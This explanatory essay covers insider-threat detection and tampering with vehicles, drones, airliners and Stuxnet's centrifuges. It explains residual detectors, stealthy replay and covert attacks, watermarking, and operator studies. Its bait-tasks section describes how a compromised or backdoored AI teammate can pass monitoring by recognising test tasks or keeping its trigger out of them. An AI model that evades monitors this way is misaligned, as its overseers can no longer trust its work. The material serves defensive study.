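Ideally, a dangerous colleague would be identified before he reaches the controls. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases in which current or former employees had sabotaged their organisation's computers. About 80% of the saboteurs had worried other people beforehand, for example by arguing with colleagues, arriving late or doing poor work.

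Because the study looked only at saboteurs, its findings make the signs sound more useful than they are. Many people who argue and arrive late never sabotage anything. Suppose that 10 employees in 100,000 will commit sabotage, that 8 of them show such signs, and that 5% of everyone else does too. The employer would have about 5,000 people to investigate, and only about one in 600 would be a saboteur. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises with any common sign of a very rare act.

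A history of depression would be an even worse basis for excluding pilots. BEA cites studies in which about 10% of people report having had a period of depression. The specialists it consulted said sudden psychosis was rare and impossible to predict, and that patients could hide their symptoms. Most thought that extensive psychiatric testing of every pilot would ground healthy ones without catching many who were ill.

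The investigators instead favoured closer checks on pilots with a known history, clearer rules on when doctors may report, and milder consequences for pilots who admit they are ill. In the French nuclear industry, an employee who becomes unfit moves to another post on the same salary. Several countries let pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants under medical supervision, which gives them one less reason to hide treatment. These measures don't require anyone to predict who is dangerous, and a wrong guess does much less harm to a healthy pilot.

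Strong evidence can also go unused. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes organisations that misread obvious warnings or never passed them on. The diagnosis of a possible psychosis was far more informative than lateness or an argument, but it never reached anyone who could ground the co-pilot. Employers can also test the work directly, for instance with bait tasks to which a supervisor already knows the answer.

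### What machines know about people

The Germanwings autopilot accepted a target altitude of 100 feet over the Alps because it could not judge whether the pilot's order made sense. A separate warning system, which had no control over the plane, sounded "Terrain, pull up" for the last 25 seconds.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that steer themselves on motorways, requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car warns the driver and, if there is still no response, asks the driver to take over. These signs show that the driver is awake, but not that the driver has noticed a hazard such as a lorry ahead.

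*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They took longer when holding a phone and responded faster when the situation was urgent. The average is a poor basis for design because individual times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over at 70 miles an hour with no emergency. At that speed a car covers about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 800 in 26. Since these drivers were in no hurry, the longest times probably overstate the delay in an emergency. Drivers may also touch the wheel before they understand the situation.

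If the driver never answers the car's request, the regulation lets the car begin a controlled stop after 10 seconds, with the hazard lights on. An aircraft can't simply stop, but Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can pick an airport and land certain small aircraft when the pilot stops responding. Airliners are further behind. In June 2025 the European regulator paused its work on letting a single pilot fly large airliners for part of a flight. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that more research and new technology are needed first. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the study behind the decision as finding that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The systems the agency wants include pilot health monitoring and awareness of security threats, according to AVweb's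 *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

A hostile human is harder for a machine to deal with than an absent one, because he is awake and attentive and so passes every test of availability. No sensor measures intent, so in practice a machine can only block particular acts. An airliner could automatically pull up before hitting the ground, whatever the pilot ordered, much as the F-16's system does when a pilot passes out. But the system would stop a suicidal pilot only if it could not be switched off from the cockpit, and the 737 MAX showed the danger of software that acts on a false reading and keeps overriding a pilot who is right. Requiring a second person, on the ground, to approve dangerous commands would avoid leaving the final decision to the machine, but the aircraft would then need a radio link that an attacker could jam or imitate.

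The ground vehicle has an easier choice because it can usually stop. When its operator leaves two questions in a row unanswered, it could halt and alert someone else instead of deciding for itself as Fong's robot did. That would cover a collapsed operator and, if the vehicle stops without waiting for an order, a jammed link. An operator who means harm would answer both questions promptly, so the vehicle would also need to refuse a few orders unless a second person confirms them.

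## How tampering shows as a departure from expected behaviour

Pilots notice trouble in a colleague because they know from standard procedures what the colleague should do next. Engineers can monitor a machine in much the same way, by using a mathematical model to predict each reading from the commands sent to the machine and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. They developed these methods to find faults. Security researchers later applied them to tampering, with mixed success, because tampering, unlike an ordinary fault, can be designed to escape notice.

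### The residual and its threshold

The residual is the difference between what a system reports and what a model of it predicts:

r = y − ŷ,

where y is the reported value and ŷ the predicted one. For the ground vehicle, the model starts from the last estimated position, adds the movement that the latest commands should have produced, and predicts the next satellite position. If it predicts 100 metres along the track and the receiver reports 103, the residual is 3 metres.

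A healthy vehicle also produces residuals, because wheels slip and receivers are noisy. A test therefore has to compare each residual with the normal scatter. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the squared residual divided by its normal variance. For a single reading this is

z = r²/σ²,

where σ is the standard error, the typical size of a residual when nothing is wrong. If normal errors follow a bell curve, z follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the chance of reaching any score by luck. Only 1% of normal scores exceed 6.63, so a team that accepts false alarms on 1% of readings sets its threshold there.

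Suppose the vehicle's standard error is 5 metres. A sudden jump of 20 metres scores (20/5)² = 16 and raises the alarm. A healthy vehicle would produce a residual that large only about once in 16,000 readings. A jump of 10 metres scores 4 and raises no alarm, nor does any jump below about 12.9 metres.

At one reading a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 36 false alarms an hour. To cut that to one every hundred hours, the team would have to raise the threshold to about 22, and the 20-metre jump would then go undetected too.

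### Small shifts that last

A test on single readings ignores whatever came before. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total, so small deviations add up if they persist. In Murguia and Ruths's version, the total after reading k is

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + z_k − b),

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ, after which the total goes back to zero. The allowance b has to be larger than the average normal score, which is 1 for a single sensor. Otherwise the total would climb to the threshold even when nothing was wrong.

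Factories often use a version that adds up r/σ with its sign, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. In his university slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends an allowance of half the shift the test should catch. For a lasting error of one standard error, which is 5 metres for the vehicle, the allowance is 0.5 and the total rises by an average of 0.5 a reading. SigmaXL, which sells statistics software, calculates that this test takes about 10 readings on average to detect such a shift, while a standard test on single readings takes about 44. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) uses a cumulative sum for the same reason, and notes that engineers can keep a separate total for each measurement and make some more sensitive than others.

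Neither test necessarily catches a slow drift. After each reading, the estimator moves its own estimate towards the reported position by a fraction L of the residual. If a false signal shifts the reported position by another d metres at each reading, the residual grows until the correction Lr equals d. It therefore settles at

r = d/L.

Suppose the drift is 1 metre per reading and the standard error is still 5 metres. If the estimator fully trusts the reported position, L is 1, the residual stays at 1 metre, and the score is 0.04. The cumulative sum doesn't detect the drift either, because a residual of 0.2 standard errors is smaller than the allowance of 0.5. After 40 readings, the vehicle's reported position is 40 metres wrong and no alarm has sounded.

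With L at 0.05, the residual would climb towards 20 metres and trip the alarm. But the estimator would then depend mostly on wheel movements, and errors from slipping wheels accumulate over a long drive. Engineers usually give weight to the satellite position because it corrects these errors.

### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

Suppose an adversary interferes with the vehicle in one hour out of 10,000, and a test raises an alarm in 99% of those hours and in 1% of ordinary hours. In a million hours of driving, the test catches 99 of the 100 hours with an attack and raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

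Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer networks. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one ordinary record in 100,000, only about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught every intrusion but raised a false alarm on one ordinary record in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems far more than the detection rate, since people soon stop investigating alarms that are mostly false.

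A second alarm helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. For the vehicle, an independent alarm from another test with the same error rates would raise the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 50%, and a third would raise it to about 99%. But two tests that rely on the same satellite receiver may both give false alarms under the same trees. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance of a real attack after both alarms is only about 2%.

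Other information about the adversary can raise confidence in an alarm as much as a second test. If attacks affect one hour in 100 in an area, a single alarm there is about 50% likely to be real. Reports of satellite interference in the Red Sea the day before the MSC Antonia ran aground were useful for this reason, even though they did not mention that ship.

### Attacks that stay inside the expected range

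Residual tests compare a report with a prediction, so an adversary who controls the report can make it match. A stealthy attack keeps the observed behaviour inside the expected range. If the false reports vary exactly as normal ones do, the test raises alarms no more often during an attack than at any other time, whatever threshold the engineers set.

Murguia and Ruths analyse attackers who know the model and keep every score just below the alarm threshold. Such an attacker could hold the ground vehicle's residual at almost 12.9 metres indefinitely if the detector tests single readings. A cumulative sum roughly halves the constant error that the attacker can hide, to about 6.1 metres with the allowance b at 1.5, because the average score can't stay above b without raising an alarm.

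Residuals that always have the same sign are unusual, so *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check on whether they still scatter randomly on both sides of zero. To pass this check, an attacker has to offset large errors in one direction with errors in the other, which limits how far the attacker can push the system.

Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, describe three kinds of attack that can leave the residual near zero while the machine does something else:

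- In a replay attack, the adversary records normal readings and plays them back while sending harmful commands. This works when normal readings look much the same from one hour to the next.
- In a covert attack, he changes the commands and subtracts the effect of the change from the readings. If he steers the vehicle 10 metres left, he adds 10 metres to the right in its reported position.
- In a zero-dynamics attack, he chooses commands whose effects don't appear in the measured readings at all, so he doesn't have to falsify them.

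Replay, covert and zero-dynamics attacks require very different amounts of knowledge about the system. According to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020), a replay attack needs no detailed knowledge. A covert attack needs a model accurate enough to calculate what to subtract from the sensor readings, and *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) assumes complete knowledge for a zero-dynamics attack.

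### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, used a replay at Iran's Natanz plant, which enriched uranium in thousands of gas centrifuges. Their fast-spinning rotors can break if the gas pressure rises. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two different attacks from the code.

The earlier version of Stuxnet infected the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges. When certain conditions in the plant coincided, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them in a loop. The legitimate control program kept running on these false readings, and the operators' screens and alarm software received them too. Meanwhile, Stuxnet closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but couldn't leave.

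The plant had separate pressure controllers that should have opened exhaust valves as the pressure rose. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet recalibrated their sensors to read any pressure as normal. The pressure controllers had a data link to the infected controller, so they were not the independent safeguard they appeared to be.

The later version attacked rotor speed, raising it from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions a minute and brought them back up. It also suspended the normal control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any display that took its figures from there would have shown the last normal value, which would have looked right because rotor speed normally stays constant. Langner found that this version did not replay recorded readings, although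 many accounts say it did.

Broken centrifuges were also a poor clue to sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put the usual failure rate at up to 10% a year. A single controller of the infected type could manage 984 centrifuges, so at that rate nearly two of them would break every week without any sabotage. The operators' screens showed disconnected centrifuges as grey dots, and the staff were used to seeing them.

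Langner argues that the attackers behind Stuxnet avoided destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once because engineers would have traced the cause. They probably wanted rotors to wear out early, as if from ordinary faults. Nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner accepts that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. The code is good evidence of how the attackers meant to deceive the operators, but much weaker evidence of how much damage they did.

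### An independent channel

In the later attack, at least 164 centrifuges slowed almost to a stop and sped up again. Langner suggests that experienced workers in the hall would have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound did not pass through the infected controllers.

An independent channel is useful when the adversary can't falsify it by the same means as the main one. The ground vehicle's camera meets this condition if the attack is a false satellite signal, but not if the adversary controls the computer that sends both the video and the position to the operator. A second display fed by the same satellite receiver doesn't help in either case.

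Xue and colleagues propose adding a second detector at the machine. The usual detector sits at the controller and checks whether the readings fit the commands the controller sent. The second uses a model of how the controller responds to check whether the commands reaching the machine fit the readings it sent. In a covert attack, the readings look right at the controller, but the altered commands reaching the machine don't fit its true readings, because the controller would have responded to those readings differently.

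The idea was tested in simulation. It covers tampering on the link between controller and machine, so it wouldn't help much against a false satellite signal, which makes the vehicle's own receiver send the wrong position. The controller responds correctly to that position, and the second detector finds nothing unusual. The second detector would also need its own protected way to report an alarm.

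### A secret signal in the commands

Physical watermarking tests whether readings are live. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond as the model predicts. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect replayed recordings. A recording contains the machine's response to an earlier random signal, and an adversary can't predict the next one.

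The ground vehicle's controller could speed it up and slow it down slightly at random. Suppose that these nudges typically shift each reading by 1 metre, independently of one another, while ordinary noise is 5 metres. No single reading would show the difference. But the controller can multiply each nudge by the matching residual, calculated without the nudge, and add up the products. If the readings are a replay, the products average zero. If they are live, the total after N readings lies about

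√N × (nudge size ÷ noise)

standard errors above zero. That comes to 4 standard errors after 400 readings, or nearly seven minutes at one reading a second. Doubling the nudges to 2 metres cuts the wait to 100 readings, but the vehicle then drives less smoothly.

Many researchers have tried to reduce this drawback. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* describes schemes that add the watermark only periodically, and others that mark the readings instead of the commands and remove the mark before the controller uses the readings. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a way to design the controller and the watermark together. Liu and colleagues let the controller learn the machine's characteristics while it runs, for cases where engineers don't know them beforehand. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks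 in Linear Systems* (2024) describes a watermark made from randomly delayed estimates of the machine's state.

A watermark does not protect against an adversary who alters live readings instead of replacing them. In an exact covert attack, the attacker subtracts only the effects of his own commands from the readings, so the response to the watermark arrives intact. The response also survives when a false satellite signal adds a slow drift to the vehicle's real movements. If malicious software takes over the computer that checks the watermark, as Stuxnet took over the controllers at Natanz, it can falsify the result of the check.

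### Bait tasks

Residuals suit machines whose behaviour engineers can predict with an equation. To test whether an image classifier or a human analyst is still reliable, a supervisor can slip a bait task, one with an answer known in advance, into ordinary work.

*DASH* uses bait tasks in a simulated surveillance team of ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst. A vehicle has to photograph an object that the command centre has planted, the AI agent receives simulated false detections, and the analyst receives images that others have already checked. Only the command centre, which is assumed to be secure, knows which tasks are baits.

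The command centre decides when to send a bait by keeping a trust score for each teammate:

T = (c + 10)/(n + 10) × e^(−0.001t).

Here n is the number of tasks since the score was last reset, c is the number of those tasks on which the teammate's result agreed with the others, and t is the time elapsed, which goes up by one with each task. When the score T falls below 0.3, the teammate gets a bait. Passing it resets the score to 1, and failing it leads to repair or replacement.

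By this formula, a teammate that always disagrees with the others gets a bait after 23 tasks, while one that always agrees gets its first after about 1,200. The baits therefore mostly confirm existing suspicions, and a compromised teammate that behaves well until one important moment would probably not face a bait before then.

The researchers ran each version of the team 100 times. In the baseline version, the members worked independently, without trust scores or defences. According to the abstract, the mission success rate under high attack rates was about 80%, eight times that of the baseline. At the highest attack rate, it was about 70% according to the results section but 60% according to the conclusion, compared with less than 10% for the baseline.

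Much of the improvement remained without the baits. With the most vulnerable teammates and a moderate attack rate, the full system succeeded in over 80% of missions. A version with the same information sharing and trust scores but no baits succeeded in about 60%, and the baseline in about 10%. The full system also took more resources to run, by 20 to 30% in most comparisons and about 50% with the most vulnerable teammates. These figures all depend on attack success rates that the researchers chose, such as 30% for vehicles and 5% for analysts. The researchers left physical trials and tests against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

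Repetition makes even a weak bait useful. If a compromised teammate fails each bait with a probability of 20%, independently, the chance that it fails at least one of ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Sound teammates sometimes fail baits by accident. If they fail 1% of baits, almost one in ten will fail at least one of ten baits. If one teammate in 100 is compromised, a teammate with at least one failure is still only about 9% likely to be compromised. If the supervisor waits for two failures, that chance rises to about 60%, but the baits then catch only 62% of compromised teammates.

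The calculation holds only if the teammate cannot recognise baits. One that recognises half of them and answers those correctly fails only 10% of baits, and ten baits catch it 65% of the time. If it recognises nine out of ten, ten baits catch it about 18% of the time. If it recognises them all, it passes every one, and under DASH's rule each pass restores its trust score to the maximum. Baits therefore have to resemble real work in timing, format and difficulty, and the supervisor has to keep replacing them.

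An AI model can also pass baits without recognising them. *DASH* describes a backdoor, a hidden change made during training, that causes a model to misclassify certain inputs and work normally on the rest. Baits without such an input can't reveal the backdoor, however many are used. The same problem arises when testing a human analyst whom an adversary has paid to overlook one particular vehicle.

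### Telling a fault from an attack

A residual shows that behaviour has departed from the model, but not why. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* points out that conventional fault tests assume physical laws govern the departure. An attacker, however, can choose a pattern that no worn part would produce, or can imitate a worn part. Evidence from outside the residual is therefore often more useful than the residual's size.

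The row on the two detectors follows from Xue and colleagues' design. The others are inferences from how faults and attacks arise.

| Evidence | Suggests a fault | Suggests tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The error follows heat, vibration or wear | The error starts when it would help an adversary |
| Other channels | One sensor disagrees with all the others | Sensors on one link agree, but an outside check disagrees |
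| Watermark | The machine responds weakly or late | Readings vary normally but don't respond |
| Two detectors | Only the controller's detector raises an alarm | The detector beside the machine raises an alarm |
| Nearby machines | They work normally | They have the same error at the same time |

None of these clues is conclusive, because a fault can also affect nearby machines and an adversary may target only one machine. A clue's value depends on how much more often it occurs with tampering than with faults. Suppose that tampering causes one anomaly in 100 and faults cause the rest. A clue that is ten times as common with tampering raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 9%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to about 50%.

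An operator can also test a suspect position by halting the ground vehicle, checking whether its reported position keeps moving, and comparing that position with a landmark on the camera. If the position is still wrong in open country, trees aren't the cause. If a new receiver with a working cable reports the same false position, the signal is a more likely cause than the old receiver. If the new receiver reports the correct position, the old one may have been faulty or someone may have altered its software, so an engineer still has to examine it.

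*On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) stresses the difference between faults and attacks because the remedy depends on it. For example, reinstalling the vehicle's software won't stop a counterfeit satellite signal, and it may erase the logs needed to identify the cause.

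## What operators notice when a vehicle or aircraft is attacked

Someone has to decide what to do when a residual test raises an alarm. A stealthy attack may raise no alarm, leaving the ground vehicle's operator with only a feeling that the marker and the camera picture don't match. Researchers have studied both situations by attacking simulated vehicles, drones and airliners while people were in charge of them.

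### Suspicion and distrust

Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, reviewed social science research on suspicion and applied it to information technology. In their theory, an operator is suspicious only when she is uncertain about what a system is doing, thinks harder about it than usual, and believes that someone may intend harm, all at the same time. "State-level" refers to a passing condition rather than a suspicious character.

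Suspicion is related to distrust, but a suspicious operator hasn't yet decided what to believe. An operator who knows that the vehicle's position marker drifts under trees distrusts it there without further checking. If she instead suspects a false satellite signal, she looks for more evidence, and because she has an adversary in mind, she may start to doubt the map and the camera as well. *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models* (2014), a companion article, provides a first questionnaire for measuring suspicion.

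### A detector that could be right, wrong or silent

Gay and colleagues used the theory in their experiment with 32 air-force officers and a simulated ground vehicle. The officers faced eight mission scenarios with the help of Sentinel, an automatic attack detector. In some scenarios Sentinel correctly reported an attack, and in others it raised a false alarm or failed to report a real attack. The researchers judged the officers' responses by how desirable they were and how long they took.

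An alert alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but an alert combined with an attack did, so they were evidently reacting to the vehicle's behaviour as well as to Sentinel. Gay's doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, describes the alert as a prompt to search more widely, and what the operator finds may make him suspicious. An officer who looked around and found nothing odd had little reason to suspect an adversary.

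False alarms therefore did little harm, and 95.3% of the responses to them were highly desirable. Missed attacks caused much more trouble. Even without an alert, the officers grew more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and chose very different responses. Gay and colleagues classed 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliance. The three percentages match 61, 11 and 14 responses out of 64, which would mean each officer faced two scenarios of each kind. If the 11 and the 14 don't overlap, about three-fifths of the responses to missed attacks were good.

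The officers who relied too much on the system seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that all was well. A detector adds to this risk, because operators without one know that only they are watching for attacks. Gay and colleagues also point out that military operators normally learn to trust their systems rather than suspect them.

The good results with false alarms may not hold outside the laboratory. Axelsson warned that people grow tired of false alarms, but the officers had little chance to do so because they saw only a few alarms, in an experiment where attacks were common.

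### Whether suspicion makes people perform worse

In the experiment, greater suspicion was associated with slower and worse responses, but this doesn't mean the officers would have done better if they had been less suspicious.

The main difficulty is that attacks make officers suspicious and also make their job harder. An officer who gets a false alarm and finds the vehicle working normally can carry on, but one whose vehicle is drifting for no stated reason has to work out what is wrong and choose a remedy. Suspicion could therefore help in the hard scenarios and still look harmful when all the scenarios are combined. The table shows this with invented numbers, chosen to give success rates close to those in the experiment (61% for missed attacks and 95% for false alarms).

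| Scenario | Good responses by suspicious officers | Good responses by other officers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | 49 of 70 (70%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| False alarm | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Both together | 68 of 90 (76%) | 88 of 110 (80%) |

In this example, suspicion greatly improves the response to a missed attack and makes no difference to false alarms. Suspicious officers still do worse overall because most of them are under attack.

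Suspicion is linked to slow responses partly by definition, because it includes extra thinking, which takes time, and the performance measure penalised time. Some officers could also have begun to suspect foul play because they were struggling, rather than the reverse.

It also isn't entirely clear whether more suspicious officers responded faster or slower. Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means they responded faster. That would contradict the later article, unless the dissertation gave faster responses a higher time score. *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017) reports the same negative link between suspicion and response quality, but this conference paper comes from the same project, so it isn't an independent replication.

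A better test would make some officers more suspicious, for instance by telling half the group that the enemy has been sending false satellite signals nearby, and then give everyone the same missions. If suspicion itself harms performance, the warned officers should do worse, even during an attack. Gay and colleagues want detectors that help a suspicious operator reach a good decision quickly; they don't recommend less suspicion.

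### Checking a drone's position by eye

An operator who suspects a false position needs something to check it against. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) studied whether people could compare a drone's camera picture with its position on a map. The camera provides an independent check because a false satellite signal moves only the map marker.

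After a tutorial and an 18-minute practice session, 36 people supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and the other with six. They also had to steer the drones around danger zones and count road junctions at each target. In an attack, a drone turned 30 to 60 degrees away from its planned heading, and 10 to 20 seconds later a message warned of a possible attack. Each participant was due to receive 15 warnings, including 7 false alarms.

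Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. A warning had an 8 in 15 (53%) chance of being real, which rose to about 85% if the participant judged the drone hacked. This is a useful improvement for people with almost no training. If only one warning in 100 had been real, a judgement that the drone was hacked would have been right only about 5% of the time.

Supervising six drones instead of three didn't significantly change how well participants detected attacks. But participants with six drones let them fly into danger zones more often, and the average damage score rose from 9.6 to 31.4. The warnings may have kept detection from getting worse, because each one indicated when to look and at which drone. The experiment didn't test whether a busy operator would notice the mismatch without a warning.

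People who took longer to check were right less often. As with the officers, this doesn't show that hurrying would have helped, because an ambiguous picture takes longer to judge and is easier to get wrong. People who played more video games did better, though only two of the 36 played daily.

In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues analysed 641 checks from the same group. Participants compared road patterns in 59% of the checks and were wrong in 15% of those. The error rate was about 20% when they used changes in terrain, such as a coastline, and 19% when they used buildings and other landmarks. With these numbers, the lower error rate for roads could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues instead modelled the order in which people did things, and found two dominant strategies with no significant difference in their success rates.

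A turn of 30 degrees or more is easy to see, so a careful adversary would avoid it. Elfar and colleagues modelled an adversary who pushes the drone off course in small steps on a map of 10 by 10 squares. When the drone is meant to fly north, the adversary can send it north-east or north-west instead, but a larger deviation would trigger the automatic detector. After three such moves, the drone could be up to three squares to either side of its estimated position. The longer the operator waits before checking, the more places the drone could have reached, and the more likely it is that one of them looks like the place where the map shows the drone.

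Their software treats this as a game against the adversary and plans both the drone's route and when the operator should check it. It prefers routes on which a diverted drone's view would clearly differ from the map. In their worked example, the drone needed more than four checks before the software could guarantee any chance of reaching the target under the worst possible attack. The estimates of how often a check would succeed came from people rating the similarity of pairs of pictures, not from live flights. Even so, the method addresses a weakness of constant monitoring by asking operators for only a few checks, at places where they are likely to judge correctly.

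### False signals in the cockpit

Airline pilots have far more training than the drone volunteers, much of it on equipment failures. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested how well that training carries over to attacks. Thirty pilots with Airbus A320 experience flew a simulator while the researchers attacked three systems, one on each flight. The pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when. A real attacker would need radio equipment costing up to about $15,000.

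The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, usually at an angle of 3 degrees. The collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, orders the pilot to climb or descend. The ground-proximity system warns when the aircraft is approaching terrain too fast.

| System attacked | First response | Later use of the system | Pilots who felt less safe |
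|---|---|---|---|
| Glideslope | 26 of 30 broke off the landing | All 26 landed by another method | 19 |
| Collision avoidance | 29 of 30 obeyed the false orders while the system was fully on | 15 reduced it to traffic alerts, 11 switched it off | 28 |
| Ground proximity | 20 of 30 broke off the landing | 12 switched it off | 14 |

One passage of the paper implies that 18 pilots switched off the ground-proximity system, but the paper's text and its count of pilots' actions both give 12.

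The false glideslope set off no alarm. It copied the real beam but led to a point 2.05 kilometres further along the runway, so an aircraft following it was too high by

2,050 m × tan 3° ≈ 107 metres.

This error stayed the same throughout the approach, so the aircraft descended in a straight line at a normal rate. Pilots could detect it only by checking their height against a source other than the beam. Some noticed when they saw the lights beside the runway, which show two red and two white on the correct path and four white when the aircraft is too high. The pilots who broke off the approach did so at an average height of 930 feet, a little over a minute before they would have touched down.

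Once the pilots had found the error, they managed it fairly easily. They knew that glideslopes sometimes fail and knew several other ways to land. Nine used satellite navigation, eight kept using the part of the landing system that gives sideways guidance, six landed by eye, and three used other radio or radar methods. Some warned that in thick cloud they wouldn't have seen the lights in time. A false beam leading to a point short of the runway would also have been much more dangerous.

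Pilots are drilled to climb steeply as soon as they get a terrain warning. Most of the 20 who broke off the approach began to climb within about 100 feet of the false alarm, which sounded at around 500 feet. They described the choice as automatic. The drill kept them safe without their having to know whether the warning was real. On the second approach they had time to think, and 19 of the 20 either ignored the warning or switched it off. Most of those who switched it off said they were sure of their position over flat ground but would have been less sure among mountains.

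False collision warnings caused the most trouble. The pilots worked out that the other aircraft weren't there, partly because air traffic control couldn't see them and partly because the warnings came far too often. Some said they normally get an order to climb or descend once a year at most. Knowing how the system usually behaves helped them diagnose the problem, but they had no checklist for false collision warnings, and the rules require pilots to obey the orders. On average they followed more than four before turning the system down. Two turned back to the departure airport, and six tried to avoid the false traffic by changing course or altitude.

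The 15 pilots who ended on traffic alerts still heard about nearby aircraft but no longer had to obey the system's orders. Three others believed the warnings were false but kept the system fully on because they thought turning it down was too risky. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because a pilot who obeys every false order makes repeated steep climbs that can injure people in the cabin and bring the aircraft closer to real traffic, while one who switches the system off loses protection from that traffic.

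Attackers can also exploit the well-drilled responses that make pilots predictable enough for colleagues to rely on. Because pilots must obey collision warnings, an attacker can make an aircraft climb by faking another aircraft below it. An attacker can also keep triggering false warnings until the crew switches the warning system off.

Smith and colleagues argue that pilots should handle a fault and an attack in much the same way, since both take away a system they need. This seems right for the first minute, because a pilot with a wrong glideslope should stop following it whatever the cause. The cause matters more when she chooses a replacement. Two separate landing systems are very unlikely to develop faults on the same approach, but an attacker may have targeted the first to push crews towards the second. Nine pilots switched to satellite navigation, which an attacker can also falsify.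 Smith and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test an attack on several systems.

Each pilot flew alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots, so one could diagnose the problem while the other flew. Eight pilots felt heavily limited by the simulator, and 18 felt somewhat limited. All the pilots faced the attacks in the same order, so by the third flight they may have been more willing to dismiss a warning. The study had no comparison group facing ordinary faults with the same symptoms, so it can't show how much harder attacks are to handle than faults.

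Smith and colleagues cite other simulator studies with similar results. Gontar and colleagues (2018) simulated attacks on ground-based navigation aids and found that pilots monitored their other instruments less well during an attack, and that a warning helped. Buch and colleagues (2019) included several navigation and flight-computer attacks in a single flight. Crews identified most of the attacks but did not notice some of them.

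### Training for attacks

Of the 30 airline pilots, 28 thought simulator training for cyber-attacks would be valuable, though the experimenter asked them in person, which may have made them more polite. Some worried that such training could teach pilots to ignore real warnings. Smith and colleagues suggest presenting each attack next to the fault it resembles and telling pilots honestly how rare attacks are.

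Drills alone may not be enough, because people can fail to use a familiar procedure when they don't expect to need it. Two studies that Smith and colleagues cite found that pilots struggled with well-practised stall recoveries when the stall surprised them. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a surprise. A ground-vehicle operator who always practises with a false position that jumps 40 metres in open country may not recognise one that drifts slowly under trees.

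The group behind Sentinel reached a similar view of military operators. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier finding that operators without specific preparation could not respond to a detected attack in time or reliably choose a good remedy. They were unfamiliar with the attacks, the remedies, and how an adversary might respond to a remedy.

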